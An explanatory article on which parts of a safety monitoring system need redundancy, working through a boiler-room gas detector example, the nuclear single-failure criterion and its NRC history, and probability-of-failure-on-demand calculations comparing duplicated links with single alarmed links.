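# Which components of a safety monitoring system need redundancy, and when an alarmed single link is acceptable

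## What is a safety monitoring system made of, and how can its parts fail?

A safety monitoring system watches a process that can do harm, such as a chemical reaction, a gas supply or a particle beam, and intervenes when the process leaves its safe limits. It may close a valve, cut the power or call an operator. The *SIS Engineering Handbook* (2018), from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, lists gas detection, emergency isolation valves, relief valves and alarms among the usual examples. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with such automatic protection.

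Any part of a monitoring system can break. The standard defence is redundancy, which means having more parts than the job needs so that the system keeps working if one fails. Redundancy costs money, adds maintenance and can make some problems worse, so nobody duplicates everything. Engineers must decide which parts need a duplicate and which can stay single as long as an alarm sounds when they fail. Companies that run AI systems face the same decision about the logs and automatic classifiers they use to monitor their models.

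Much of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61511, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for refineries, chemical works and similar plants. IEC (2003) set out the definitions in the first edition, which IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) replaced.

### A gas detector and its valve

In a boiler room with a natural gas supply, for example, a detector under the ceiling measures the gas in the air. A cable carries the reading to a control unit, which shuts a valve on the supply pipe outside the room if the reading exceeds a set limit. Two side branches leave the control unit. One writes each event to a log, and the other sounds a horn and sends a message to the person on duty.

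Chemical plants use the same pattern, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2015) describes as a sensor, a "logic solver" and a final control element, commonly a valve. IEC also includes cables, tubing and power supplies in the system. Here "link" means any part of the chain that passes on a signal, a record or a decision, including the cables and the route by which a message reaches the person on duty.

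The safety function is what the system must do to prevent a particular harm. Engineers try to word it precisely. *Functional Safety* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2008), a reprint of the IEC's guidance on the standard, gives the example of a named valve that must close within 5 seconds when the pressure in a named vessel reaches 100 bar. That wording specifies the condition, the action and the time allowed. For the boiler room, the function might be to shut the supply valve within 5 seconds once the gas reading reaches a fifth of the concentration that can explode. The room is in its safe state, meaning the harm cannot occur, once the valve is shut and the gas already in the room has cleared.

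### Dangerous failures and spurious actions

A dangerous failure stops the safety function from working when someone needs it. In a spurious action, the system intervenes when nothing is wrong. Each part of the boiler-room chain can fail in both ways.

| Part | Dangerous failure | Spurious action |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Dust clogs the inlet and the reading stays at zero | Paint fumes push the reading over the limit |
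| Cable | The cable breaks, and the control unit treats the missing signal as clean air | Electrical interference produces a false high reading |
| Control unit | The software hangs while it is holding the valve open | A technician sets the limit too low |
| Valve | Rust jams the valve open | The coil that holds the valve open burns out |
| Event log | The disk fills up, and the record of a leak is missing | False entries send engineers looking for a leak that never happened |
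| Alert to a person | The message goes to someone who has left the company | The horn sounds in a room without gas |

Whether a fault is dangerous depends on the safety function. *Random Failure*, a lexicon page on which the International Association of Drilling Contractors (IADC) reproduces definitions from an ISO technical report, gives the example of a valve that fails to close. The failure is dangerous if a safety system has to close that valve; otherwise it does not matter.

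The log is a side branch because the gas valve can still close if the log fails, but engineers then lose the means of finding out what happened. *Machine Protection* (Schmidt, 2016), an overview of how the physics laboratory CERN and others protect particle accelerators, lists "provide the evidence" as a separate principle, alongside protecting the machine and keeping the beam running. After a stop or a near miss, engineers need synchronised records from all the relevant systems. The alert to a person is a side branch only if the valve closes automatically. If the person on duty is meant to close it by hand, that person is part of the main chain, and IEC requires designers to include the availability and reliability of the human action in their calculations.

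Spurious actions are the less worrying kind of failure, but they still disrupt operation. In Schmidt's example, a temperature sensor gives a wrong reading, which switches off a magnet's power supply and stops the whole accelerator even though there is no risk. He wants designers to minimize such false stops and explicitly treats this as a trade-off between protection and operation.

The table leaves out cases where a monitor misses a hazard even though no part has broken. For example, a working detector near the floor can miss natural gas, which is lighter than air and collects under the ceiling. The detector maker MSA Safety warns that a badly placed detector can miss a leak even when it is functioning properly, and reports that some engineers therefore want gas detection only as a supplement to a plant's safety system. An outage occurs when a monitor is not running, while a miss occurs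 when a running monitor classifies a harmful case as harmless. An alarm on the detector's health can reveal an outage but not a miss.

### Revealed and hidden failures

People notice a spurious action at once because the boiler goes out. Dangerous failures are usually harder to notice. A valve that has rusted open looks the same as a working open valve until somebody tries to close it.

The IADC page defines a failure as "immediately revealed" if staff can see it as soon as it happens or automatic checks catch it quickly. A failure that comes to light only in a periodic test does not count, and it can stay hidden for up to a year if the test is annual. The usual way to find such failures is what IEC calls a proof test, in which a technician releases a little test gas at the detector and watches whether the valve closes.

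Some failures go undetected even then. Suppose the technician wedges the valve open during every test to keep the boiler running. The test then covers the detector, the cable and the control unit, but not the valve. A jammed valve is therefore a nondetectable failure, meaning that no test, alarm or odd reading will reveal it before a leak. Whether a failure is detectable depends on the testing routine as much as on the device.

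Diagnostic coverage is the rate of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. If the control unit's self-checks catch 60 of every 100 dangerous detector failures, coverage is 60%, and the other 40 stay undetected until a proof test or a leak. IEC explicitly excludes proof tests from the figure, so frequent proof testing is useful but does not raise coverage.

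### Demands and the time to harm

A demand is an occasion on which the safety function is needed, here a gas leak. A failed detector causes no harm until there is a demand, so an accident requires both a detector failure and a leak. IEC calls this demand mode. In continuous mode, failure of the safety function is enough to create the hazard by itself. Under the IEC standard, the continuous-mode criteria normally apply when demands come more often than once a year, because when demands are frequent, one soon follows nearly every dangerous failure, and the rate of hazardous events approaches the rate of dangerous failures.

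Demands on a safety system often arise because the ordinary controls have failed, for example when a regulator lets the pressure climb. If the safety system used the same sensor as the regulator, one fault could both create the demand and disable the protection against it. The textbook chapter *Safety Instrumented Functions and Systems* therefore describes a logic solver, and often sensors, that are separate from the regular control system.

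The time to harm (called "process safety time" in functional-safety standards) is the time between a demand the system fails to meet and someone getting hurt. The whole chain has to act within that time. For an accelerator, Schmidt adds up four intervals: the time to detect the failure, to transmit the signal, to stop the beam at its source, and for the particles already under way to pass. The boiler room has the same four, with the gas left in the pipe beyond the valve in place of the particles. With invented but plausible numbers of 15 seconds for the detector, 1 for the signal, 5 for the valve and 10 for the leftover gas, the chain needs 31 seconds. That is fast enough if a broken pipe takes a minute to fill the room to an explosive level, but too slow if it takes 20 seconds.

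The time to harm also determines whether a person can be part of the protection. Schmidt calculates that at one location in the European Spallation Source, an accelerator in Lund, Sweden, a stray beam would start to melt metal after about 200 microseconds. He wants the beam off in about a tenth of that time, which is too fast for an operator to help. But when beam losses build up over many seconds, the crew can still take part in the decision.

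### Voting

With one detector, a single dangerous failure leaves the boiler room unprotected. A second detector can cover for that failure, but somebody has to decide what happens when the two disagree. Engineers call such a rule voting, and IEC writes it as "M out of N", meaning that M of the N independent channels are enough to trigger the action. A channel is a complete set of parts that can produce the protective signal by itself.

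Under a one-of-two rule, either detector can shut the valve, so a leak goes undetected only if both fail. But either detector can also shut the boiler down by mistake, so there are now two sources of false shutdowns instead of one.

A two-of-two rule shuts the valve only if both detectors report gas, so paint fumes at one of them no longer stop the boiler. But if either detector stops working, the valve stays open during a leak. With two detectors that can fail this way, the room is less protected than it was with one, so having two detectors is not in itself evidence of safety.

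The compromise is to shut the valve when two of three detectors signal danger. The system then still works if one detector fails, and a single false reading can't shut the valve. In general, an M-out-of-N arrangement survives N − M dangerous failures and acts spuriously only after M false signals.

| Rule | Dead detectors it survives | False readings needed to stop the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0 | 1 |
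| One of two | 1 | 1 |
| Two of two | 0 | 2 |
| Two of three | 1 | 2 |

The two-of-three compromise is slightly worse than it looks in the table. Only one pair of failures can defeat a one-of-two arrangement, but with three detectors, any of three pairs can. Likewise, any of three pairs of false readings can cause a false alarm. The arrangement also needs a third detector.

The first failure also changes the voting rule. If one of three detectors is stuck at zero, the remaining two must both report gas to stop the boiler, so the room is back to two of two. If one is stuck at a high reading, a single false high reading from another will stop the boiler. The IADC definitions use this second case to show that the same sensor fault can be harmless when it comes first and cause a shutdown when it comes second. Redundant parts therefore need monitoring as well, because otherwise the spare can be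 used up without anyone knowing.

*Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), guidance from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a design in which two transmitters measure the same thing and a relay passes on the lower signal. An alarm for each transmitter compares that transmitter's output with the selected signal. If one alarm trips, staff know they have lost redundancy and can make repairs. The process needs to shut down only if both trip. With three transmitters, the design uses the middle value, so one wildly high or low reading has little effect.

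Valves can also be piped in a voting arrangement. Two valves in series on the gas pipe form a one-of-two arrangement, because closing either stops the flow. If they are in parallel, both have to close.

All of this assumes that the channels fail separately. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* gives the current definition of common-cause failures as concurrent failures of different devices that result from a single event and not from each other. For example, a technician who calibrates all three detectors from the same mislabelled gas bottle can disable them all. Diverse redundancy, in which the duplicates work on different principles, is a partial defence.

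### Failing closed and failing open

In the boiler room, the system gives the same reading when the cable breaks as when there is no gas. A designer can make those two readings different, so guarding against a broken cable does not always require a second cable.

LANL describes the equivalent fault in a heating system where high temperature is the danger and the transmitter's signal rises with temperature. If the signal disappears, the controller reads the loss as cold and adds heat, and the high-temperature alarm stays silent. A low-signal alarm would catch only a sudden loss. If the signal fades slowly, the controller compensates with more heat, and nothing indicates that anything is abnormal. A separate alarm circuit connected directly to the sensor would catch the slow fade. LANL prefers a transmitter whose signal falls as the temperature rises, so that the controller reads a lost signal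 as overheating and turns off the heat.

The gas valve can follow the same logic. A spring pushes it shut, and an electromagnet holds it open for as long as the control unit supplies current. If someone cuts the cable, a fuse blows or the power goes out, the magnet releases and the spring closes the valve. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator, also works this way. Schmidt explains that operation requires an active signal, and that the protection system treats its absence as a request to remove the beam.

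Such a design fails closed: when the system loses the link, the supervised process stops. A design that fails open lets the process carry on unsupervised. (Valve makers use the same words for the position of the valve, which can confuse. In LANL's heat exchanger the steam valve should fail closed, but a refrigerant valve should fail open, since there the danger is too little cooling.)

Failing closed turns each lost signal into a spurious stop, and it does nothing about a control unit that hangs while still supplying current. For that fault, engineers add a watchdog, a timer that cuts the output if the software stops resetting it. Failing closed also requires a safe state for the process to go to. IEC notes that in some situations a safe state exists only while the process remains under continuous control. In those situations, a design that switches everything off may cause an accident.

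### The decision for each part

Engineers can duplicate each part in the chain, put an alarm on it, make it fail closed, or accept it as it is. They can also combine these options.

In the boiler room, the valve should close if the cable fails, because a cold boiler does little harm and a spring-loaded valve is inexpensive. If the detector slowly loses sensitivity, its signal continues and no fault alarm sounds, which is a reason to install a second one. One log is enough if an alarm sounds when it stops recording, since the valve closes without it. The horn may need neither a backup nor a fault alarm if the valve closes automatically.

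Accepting a part as it is leaves a residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all protective measures and that someone knowingly accepts. A common test for when to stop reducing risk is whether it is "as low as reasonably practicable". ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018), a manufacturer's glossary, explains this as the point where further improvements would be disproportionately costly.

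An alarm is usually cheaper than a duplicate and does not stop the process, but the protection is gone until someone repairs the failed part or stops the process. A maximum repair time can limit this exposure. In the example on the IADC page, it is 8 hours, after which the operators shut the process down even if the repair is nearly finished. The risk during those 8 hours depends on how often the part fails and how often the protection is needed. Many safety engineers also start from the single-failure criterion, which requires the safety function to still work after any one failure in the system. A single link that does not fail closed breaks that rule, even with an alarm, so anyone who wants to keep it has to justify the exception.

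## How does a single-failure analysis decide what must be redundant?

The nuclear industry has the most detailed version of the single-failure criterion. US regulators drew it up in the mid-1960s, and in 1971 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) included it in IEEE 279, its standard for reactor protection systems. Under that standard, one failure anywhere in such a system "shall not prevent proper protection system action when required". IEEE 379 (IEEE, 1972), a guide to the analysis, notes that designers can also use other methods to achieve reliability, such as periodic testing and numerical reliability goals.

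The 1971 sentence leaves some awkward questions open. One fault may knock out several other parts, and an old fault may be lying unnoticed when a new one occurs. The present form of the criterion deals with both. During an accident, the safety systems must perform their function in spite of:

- any single detectable failure, together with all the nondetectable failures that the analysts have identified
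- all further failures that the single failure causes
- all failures that cause the accident or follow from it

If a fire cracks the gas pipe in the boiler room and burns through a detector cable, the analyst treats the loss of the cable as a consequence of the accident and then assumes one more failure besides that loss.

The current text of the single-failure criterion is in clause 5.1 of IEEE 603-2018, a general standard for nuclear safety systems. The last edition of IEEE 379, which explains the analysis, came out in 2014. IEEE (1994), a catalogue entry that is kept up to date, lists that edition as "inactive-reserved", a status for standards that have gone ten years without a revision. The active document is a guide, IEEE 379.1, and IEEE (2024) refers its readers to clause 5.1 of IEEE 603 for the criterion itself.

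In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the methods of analysis it accepts in Regulatory Guide 1.53. The 1973 version endorsed IEEE's 1972 guide with some conditions, and the NRC did not revise it for thirty years, while IEEE published four new editions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2003), in *Draft Final Revision 1 to Regulatory Guide 1.53*, reported that plant owners had been using various editions. The committee, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, recommended an update based on the 2000 edition, and the NRC announced the revised guide that November (*Regulatory Guide; Issuance, Availability*, 2003). Operating plants could keep the version they had committed to in their licences, so two reactors of different ages may have passed different forms of the analysis.

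### From the accident to the failed part

Satish Aggarwal, who wrote the revised guide, took the committee through the procedure in September 2003. The transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 505th Meeting* (2003), includes his slides. For each "design basis event", meaning an accident that the plant must be able to withstand, the analyst takes five steps:

1. Name the safety function, such as cooling the reactor core.
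2. List the protective actions that could perform it, such as spraying the core or injecting water.
3. Find the minimal sets of equipment that are enough to perform the function. IEEE calls each set a safety group. In one of Aggarwal's examples, a spray system and two low-pressure injection subsystems together make up a group that can cool the core.
4. Check whether the groups are independent. There should be at least two that have no relays, switchgear, power sources or even locations in common.
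5. Where groups do share something, fail the shared parts systematically and see whether the function survives.

A single failure can disable two safety groups only if they have something in common, so checking their independence saves a great deal of work by letting the analyst concentrate on the shared parts. A safety group is wider than a channel because it includes the pumps or valves that act on the protective signal.

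A component can fail in several ways, and the analyst has to consider each one separately. A power supply, for instance, can go dead or deliver too little voltage. Each failure may occur before the accident or at any time during it.

"Single" refers to the initial fault, however far the damage spreads. Paul Loeser of the NRC staff gave the example of a power spike, where all the unfused equipment it burns out is part of the same single failure. Stephen Rosen, a committee member, counted an operator later forgetting a required action as a second failure, which takes the case outside the criterion.

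### Two gas detectors on one data link

Suppose the boiler room now has two gas detectors under a one-of-two rule, meaning either can shut the supply valve. Both send readings to the control unit over the same data link and run on the same power supply. The accident is a gas leak, and the safety function is to shut the valve.

Two minimal sets of equipment can detect the leak and report it: detector A with the link and the power supply, and detector B with the link and the power supply. These sets are not independent, so the analyst has to fail each part in turn. For now, assume that the control unit leaves the valve open if readings stop arriving. (A full analysis would include the control unit and the valve, which are also single parts.)

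| Part | How it fails | What the control unit loses | Does the valve still shut in a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | Sticks at zero | A's reading | Yes, B shuts it |
| Detector B | Sticks at zero | B's reading | Yes, A shuts it |
| Data link | Stops delivering readings | Both readings | No |
| Data link | Keeps delivering an old reading | Both true readings | No |
| Power supply | Goes dead | Both readings | No |
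| Power supply | Voltage sags and both detectors read low | Both true readings | No |

The second detector protects the room only against the loss of a detector. The system fails the analysis in four of the six rows, even though a buyer who counts sensors would call it redundant.

A second link and a second power supply would fix all four, provided that each serves only one detector and a fault in one cannot spread to the other. A cheaper fix for two of the rows is to have the control unit fail closed when readings stop arriving. The safety function then still works after a link or power supply dies, so the design satisfies the criterion for those failures without a duplicate.

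Failing closed does not help if the link keeps delivering an old reading, because the signal still looks normal to the control unit. NRC's *Design Practices for Communications and Workstations in Highly Integrated Control Rooms* distinguishes between losing a message and delivering data that look valid but are wrong. Designers can make the system treat some wrong data as a lost message. For example, if each reading carries the time of measurement, the control unit can reject a stale one and shut the valve. A power supply whose voltage can sag needs a similar safeguard, such as a monitor that cuts off the detectors when the voltage leaves its permitted range. Any failure that these measures do not catch is still a reason not to rely on a single link or supply.

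### What an alarm changes

If the data link is given a fault alarm and nothing else changes, the answer in the table is still "no". When the link fails, a horn sounds and the person on duty calls a technician, but the valve stays open if gas leaks before the technician has finished. Even a very fast repair would not satisfy the criterion, because the analyst must also consider a link that fails ten seconds after the gas pipe breaks, when there is no time to repair anything.

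Under the single-failure criterion, the system must survive a detectable failure, so an alarm cannot take the place of redundancy. The criterion mentions only "detectable" failures, which can be misread to mean that detection is enough.

An alarm changes the condition the analyst assumes the system is in when the accident begins. Staff can find and repair detectable failures, so the analyst does not have to assume that any are already present and can consider them one at a time. A nondetectable failure may have been in the system for years. Under IEEE 379, designers should preferably change the equipment or the test so that the failure becomes detectable. If they don't, they must assume that it has already happened, and the function must then survive a further single failure as well. IEEE (2014) includes an annex with examples of nondetectable failures.

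Suppose each detector in the boiler room has a dust filter over its inlet. The technician removes the filters before every test and releases the test gas directly at the sensors. If a blocked filter sets off no alarm and the reading still looks normal, nobody will learn of the blockage before a leak. The analyst must therefore assume that both filters are blocked. Neither detector can then sense a leak, so the safety function is lost before the analyst adds a single failure, and a third or fourth detector of the same kind would not help.

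If the technician leaves the filters on during the test, a blocked filter becomes a detectable failure. The analyst can then assume that only one detector fails at a time, and the pair passes. This change to the test procedure is free and solves a problem that extra detectors could not. If only detector B had a filter, the old test would be almost as bad, because the analyst would have to assume B had already failed, and losing A would then leave no working detector.

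So under this criterion, alarms and tests matter most on parts that already have a duplicate, because they justify the assumption that the duplicate is working.

That assumption can be generous. An alarm may reveal a failure within a second and an annual test may take a year, but the analyst counts both failures as detectable and treats them alike. Two detectors tested once a year can pass the analysis even though one of them might be dead for eleven months. Maintenance also reduces redundancy. While detector A is on the technician's bench, the room depends entirely on B, and one failure would leave it unprotected. ENCO's *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a report for Canada's nuclear regulator, reviews international requirements with particular attention to testing, maintenance and repair.

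### Which functions the criterion covers

The single-failure criterion applies only where a regulator or another standard calls for it. IEEE (2014) explicitly declined to identify the systems that must meet it, and set requirements only for how to apply it. IEEE 603 covers only safety systems, which limit the consequences of design basis events, though IEEE adds that many of the same principles may suit related equipment, such as the displays that staff consult after an accident.

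Records and displays therefore don't always need redundancy. The boiler-room log doesn't need it, because the valve can close without the log. Neither does an office screen that shows the gas level, as long as nobody needs the screen to shut the valve.

People can break that condition without changing any equipment. *Safety and Nonsafety Communications and Interactions in International Nuclear Power Plants* (Kisner, Mullens and colleagues, 2007) describes a common design in which nonessential displays sit on their own network and receive data from the safety network through a one-way gateway, so the displays can't disturb the safety network. These displays show more detail than the safety-grade ones, and operators may become used to relying on them alone. But they can become corrupted or unavailable when the plant is in trouble. Kisner and colleagues call for rigorous administrative control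 to prevent this reliance. Without it, a display that didn't have to be redundant may become part of the safety function.

The result also depends on how the function is worded. In the NRC transcript, committee member Graham Leitch describes a boiling-water reactor with a single system for injecting water at high pressure. If the whole system fails, operators can lower the reactor's pressure and inject water with the low-pressure pumps. Leitch points out that the plant fails the analysis if the function is to inject water at high pressure, but passes if it is to cool the core.

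Loeser answered that an analyst cannot define the function as one system's job and then assume that the whole system fails, since any design would fail that test. To consider losing the whole injection system, the analyst has to define the function more broadly, as cooling the core. If the function is injecting water, the analyst assumes that one valve, pipe or sensor fails at a time, and the system should still work.

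This rule is sensible, but it leaves the analyst to choose how broadly to define the function. In the boiler room, the function could be "shut the gas valve" or "protect people from an explosion". Under the second definition, a horn that clears the room might count as another means of protection, and a single valve could pass. Whether it should pass depends on whether people can get out in time and whether the horn relies on the same detectors as the valve. A broad definition is legitimate if the other means of protection works by itself.

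Backups of a different kind may even be better than duplicates. Mario Bonaca, then the committee's chairman, recalled that the Vermont Yankee plant had only one high-pressure injection train but several other means of cooling. He said the calculated frequency of core damage at such older plants was very low. Rosen thought their varied equipment gave them better protection against a fault that disables all equipment of one type.

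### Shared equipment

Two reactors on one site sometimes share equipment, such as an emergency diesel generator. The 1972 guide gave no explicit instructions for this, but later editions did. The slides in the NRC transcript list three requirements. The safety systems of both reactors must survive a single failure in the shared equipment. Each reactor must also survive a single failure in its own equipment, even if the other reactor has a failure in its own equipment at the same time. And a failure in one reactor must not spread to the other in a way that disables the shared system.

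George Apostolakis, another committee member, objected that two simultaneous failures go against the idea of a single-failure rule. Rosen replied that the failures are in two different units. The requirement makes sense if one compares the reactors to two boiler rooms that share a backup battery. A fault in the first room is no reason to assume that all the equipment in the second is working perfectly, so the battery has to be adequate for both rooms.

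### Pipes, wires and failures that nobody counts

Passive components, such as pipes, tanks and wires, do their job without moving or switching. In electrical systems they count like any other part, so a wire that comes loose is a single failure. Mechanical systems are treated more leniently, and the experts at the 2003 meeting had some difficulty agreeing on which passive failures count. A broken pipe is often the accident itself, in which case the analyst looks for a further failure elsewhere. Loeser thought that a broken pipe in the system that responds to the accident could be the single failure. Apostolakis pointed out that in many older plants both emergency cooling trains draw water through one suction line, and that the loss of this line does not count as a single failure. Bonaca said that nobody would design a plant that way today. Rosen agreed because separate lines are better practice,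 not because the regulations strictly forbid a shared one.

In the 2000 edition of IEEE 379, the analysis explicitly includes sensing lines, the small pipes that connect a sensor to the process it measures. Aggarwal confirmed to Leitch that this goes all the way back to the openings in the reactor vessel. Two pressure sensors on one sensing line are therefore not redundant, since a single blockage can make both readings wrong. The same goes for two programs that read one data feed.

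Engineers may also leave a failure out of the analysis because they consider it too unlikely. The standard example is failure of the reactor vessel, since no plant has a spare. The NRC slides allow an exclusion based on reliability analysis, probability assessment, operating experience, engineering judgement or any combination of them. Taken literally, this makes judgement alone enough, so a designer would be strongly tempted to exclude the failure of a single part that is inconvenient to duplicate. IEEE's *Correction Sheet* (1995) quotes a narrower purpose from the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, which lets a probabilistic assessment remove events and failures that are "not credible". That would be hard to argue for a data link or a power supply that has failed before.

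Probability calculations cannot replace the single-failure analysis, however, and passing that analysis is only a minimum. According to the same correction sheet, IEEE also calls for a probabilistic assessment if there are reasonable signs that a design meets the single-failure criterion but misses its reliability requirements.

The largest gap in the analysis is common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several redundant parts. The analyst checks for shared equipment and shared locations, and follows a single failure through to its consequences. But IEEE 379 exempts design deficiencies because quality control and testing are expected to deal with them. That is hard to accept for software, since every channel that runs the same program has the same flaws. At the 2003 meeting, David Zaprazny, who chaired IEEE's working group on the standard, said that a design error can be a single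 failure. When Ralph Caruso of the committee's staff then asked why the standard exempts design deficiencies, the answer was that a separate IEEE standard covers digital computers. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* also addresses the problem.

Quality control does not always catch such flaws. Kisner and colleagues describe a research reactor whose control software passed its functional tests, but the vendor had never pressed more than one control switch at a time during those tests. When a trainee later pressed two buttons at once, the software began to withdraw a control rod, which it should not have done in that operating mode, and did not stop when the trainee let go of the button. An operator had to shut the reactor down by hand. The fault was in the written requirements, so a second computer running software written to the same requirements could have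 failed in the same way.

### Does the redundancy end up in the right places?

The criterion is simple to apply because it needs no failure rates. An engineer can use it on new equipment that has no operating record, and two engineers with the same drawings should reach much the same answer. But without failure rates, it gives the same weight to parts that break every year and parts that hardly ever break. Rosen complained at the 2003 meeting that serious accidents, in any industry, almost always involve several things going wrong together.

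In the same year the NRC's commissioners asked their staff to look into alternatives to the single-failure criterion. In June 2005 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the results in *Draft Commission Paper on Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion*. It found that searching for the worst single failure makes designers study weaknesses systematically, and that the resulting designs have generally been robust. But it also found that redundancy had not always made systems reliable enough. Common-cause failures, several independent failures at once, failures of support systems and multiple human errors can defeat a redundant design. The NRC had already needed to add rules for particular cases, including a total loss of AC power and, after the Three Mile Island accident, the availability of backup feedwater.

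The committee's most striking evidence came from the staff's computer models of plant risk. The staff varied the redundancy of different systems and calculated the effect on core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage the reactor core. The effect was about a hundred times larger for some systems than for others, so removing redundancy could make core damage much more frequent or have almost no effect, depending on the system.

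These results come from models and depend on the failure rates used in them. The letter also does not name the systems at either end of the range. Still, a hundredfold difference is too large to dismiss. It is evidence that under a uniform rule, some money goes to duplicates that hardly reduce the risk. This does not show that redundancy is generally wasteful, since in the same calculations, losing it greatly increased the risk for some systems.

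The staff considered continuing as before, changing the criterion whenever a particular licensing question required it. It also developed three broader alternatives.

The first would have changed the accidents and failures that designers have to assume. Analysts would estimate how often each sequence of events occurs and drop those that are rare enough, including the assumed single failure where appropriate. They could also add missing sequences. A plant owner would have to show that the excluded sequences remain infrequent in total, because many individually negligible risks can add up.

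Another option would have kept the criterion but relaxed it for less important equipment. Plants would have ranked all their systems by contribution to safety, and equipment formally classified as safety-related but contributing little could have had less redundancy.

The most ambitious proposal was to set numerical reliability targets for each safety function. Functions that respond to frequent events would need more redundancy and diversity than functions for rare events. The owner would choose the targets and show that the plant as a whole met its limits on core damage and large releases of radioactivity. This approach fits the evidence best, since it puts the effort where the risk is. It is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a plant has a second pump but can't easily tell whether a pump fails on one demand in a thousand or one in five hundred. The committee noted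 that the NRC would still have to define what counts as noncompliance with a reliability target.

The staff recommended none of the three, and the committee agreed that a choice would be premature. The work was preliminary and some technical difficulties remained. Ranking equipment or setting reliability targets would also affect the failures that accident analyses assume, so those two proposals might not work without the first. All three needed more resources than the existing approach, and the staff had not yet heard enough from plant owners and others to know whether the benefit would justify the extra resources.

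The final staff paper, SECY-05-0138, is dated August 2, 2005. In May 2006, the NRC announced that it was considering new risk-informed licensing rules that reactor developers could use instead of the existing ones, and that the work on the single-failure criterion would become part of that effort. NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) developed the general idea further for future plants.

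The old criterion has nevertheless outlasted these plans. Twenty years after the committee's letter, NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed to incorporate into US regulations the latest edition of IEEE 603, which includes the single-failure criterion in clause 5.1.

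## How much protection does an alarm on a single link buy?

The single-failure criterion does not depend on how long a link stays broken. But the duration matters a great deal in the boiler room, because a gas leak is far less likely to happen during an hour-long outage than a year-long one. Engineers account for this with the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance, averaged over time, that the safety function is unavailable when it is needed. By this measure, a single link with a good alarm can be more reliable than two links without one, as long as repairs are fast and the alarm works.

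### How long a failure lasts

The chance that a link is dead at a random moment is the fraction of time it spends dead, which is roughly its failure rate multiplied by how long each failure lasts. *Reliability and Availability* (2024), guidance from a functional-safety group called the 61508 Association, derives the standard formulas from this idea.

A failure that raises an alarm lasts as long as the repair. A hidden failure lasts until the next proof test. It is about equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the test interval. For a single link, this gives:

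**Probability of failure on demand ≈ hidden failure rate × T/2 + revealed failure rate × R**

T is the test interval and R is the average time from the alarm to a working link. Both rates count only dangerous failures. Diagnostic coverage determines the split between them: with 95% coverage, 95% of dangerous failures go into the second term and 5% into the first. (Strictly, the failures that turn up in a test take time to repair as well, but this is usually negligible next to half a test interval.)

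The first term tends to dominate. *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, a Norwegian university compendium (Lundteigen, 2026), gives the example of a sensor with four dangerous failures per million hours. Automatic checks catch three of the four, repairs take 8 hours, and the sensor is tested once a year. The probability of failure on demand is 0.0044. The failures that the checks catch contribute only 0.00002 of that, and the rest comes from the one in four that they miss.

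### A pair and the failures it shares

Now suppose there are two links without alarms, and either one is enough. The safety function fails only if both are dead. If a technician tests both links on the same day each year, the average probability of this is (λT)²/3, where λ is the dangerous failure rate of one link and T is the time between tests. Squaring the average for a single link gives (λT)²/4, which is too low because the links' dead periods tend to overlap. Both links almost certainly work just after a test, and the chance that each has failed grows over the following year.

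Some failures also strike both links at once. Engineers write β (beta) for the share of a link's dangerous failures that do so. For those failures, the pair is no better than a single link. The 61508 Association's *Reliability*, a companion document on fault-tolerant systems, therefore treats the two kinds separately:

**Probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2**

Beta is hard to measure because common-cause failures are rare. Lundteigen puts the typical range at 1% to 10% and describes two ways of choosing a value. One is to look it up in a data handbook, where a draft from 2009 suggests 7% for fire and gas detectors. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) draws on operating experience in the petroleum industry for its values. The other way is to fill in a checklist. In one for machinery, a design gets 5 points for routing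 the cables separately, 10 for sensors that work on different physical principles and 4 for designers who understand common-cause failures. A score above 85 gives a beta of 1%, and a score of 35 or less gives 10%. The precautions on the checklist are sensible, but the resulting beta is closer to a structured guess than to a measurement.

Even a small beta limits how much further duplicates reduce the probability of failure. Lundteigen compares systems with different numbers of the same device, which has one hidden dangerous failure per million hours, an annual test and a beta of 5%. A second device reduces the probability of failure on demand from 0.0044 to 0.00024. A third reduces it only to 0.00022, and a fourth makes no visible difference. If beta were left out, the third device would seem to reduce the probability by a further factor of 150.

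### The boiler-room link in figures

Suppose the data link in the boiler room has one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. A technician tests it once a year (every 8,760 hours), and beta is 5%.

- **Single link, no alarm:** 0.00001 × 4,380 = 0.044.
- **Two links, no alarm:** (0.95 × 0.0876)²/3 + 0.05 × 0.0438 = 0.0023 + 0.0022 = 0.0045.
- **Single link, alarm with 95% coverage, 8-hour repair:** 0.0000005 × 4,380 + 0.0000095 × 8 = 0.0022 + 0.0001 = 0.0023.

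These figures are easy to check by counting. In 10,000 such boiler rooms, about 876 links fail in a year. Without alarms, each failed link stays dead for half a year on average, so about 438 are dead at any moment, a fraction of 0.044. With alarms, 832 of the failures last 8 hours each and the other 44 last 4,380 hours each, for a total of about 198,500 dead hours out of 87.6 million, or 0.0023. In 10,000 pairs, about 44 common-cause failures a year last half a year each, contributing 0.0022. The remaining 0.0023 for pairs comes from separate failures that overlap.

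The formulas slightly overstate the chance of failure because they treat it as rising linearly between tests. Without that simplification, the result is 0.043 for the unalarmed link and 0.0044 for the pair.

| Design | Probability of failure on demand | Demands missed |
|---|---|---|
| Single link, no alarm | 0.044 | 1 in 23 |
| Pair, no alarms | 0.0045 | 1 in 220 |
| Single link, alarm, 8-hour repair | 0.0023 | 1 in 440 |
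| Single link, alarm, 10-day repair | 0.0045 | 1 in 220 |
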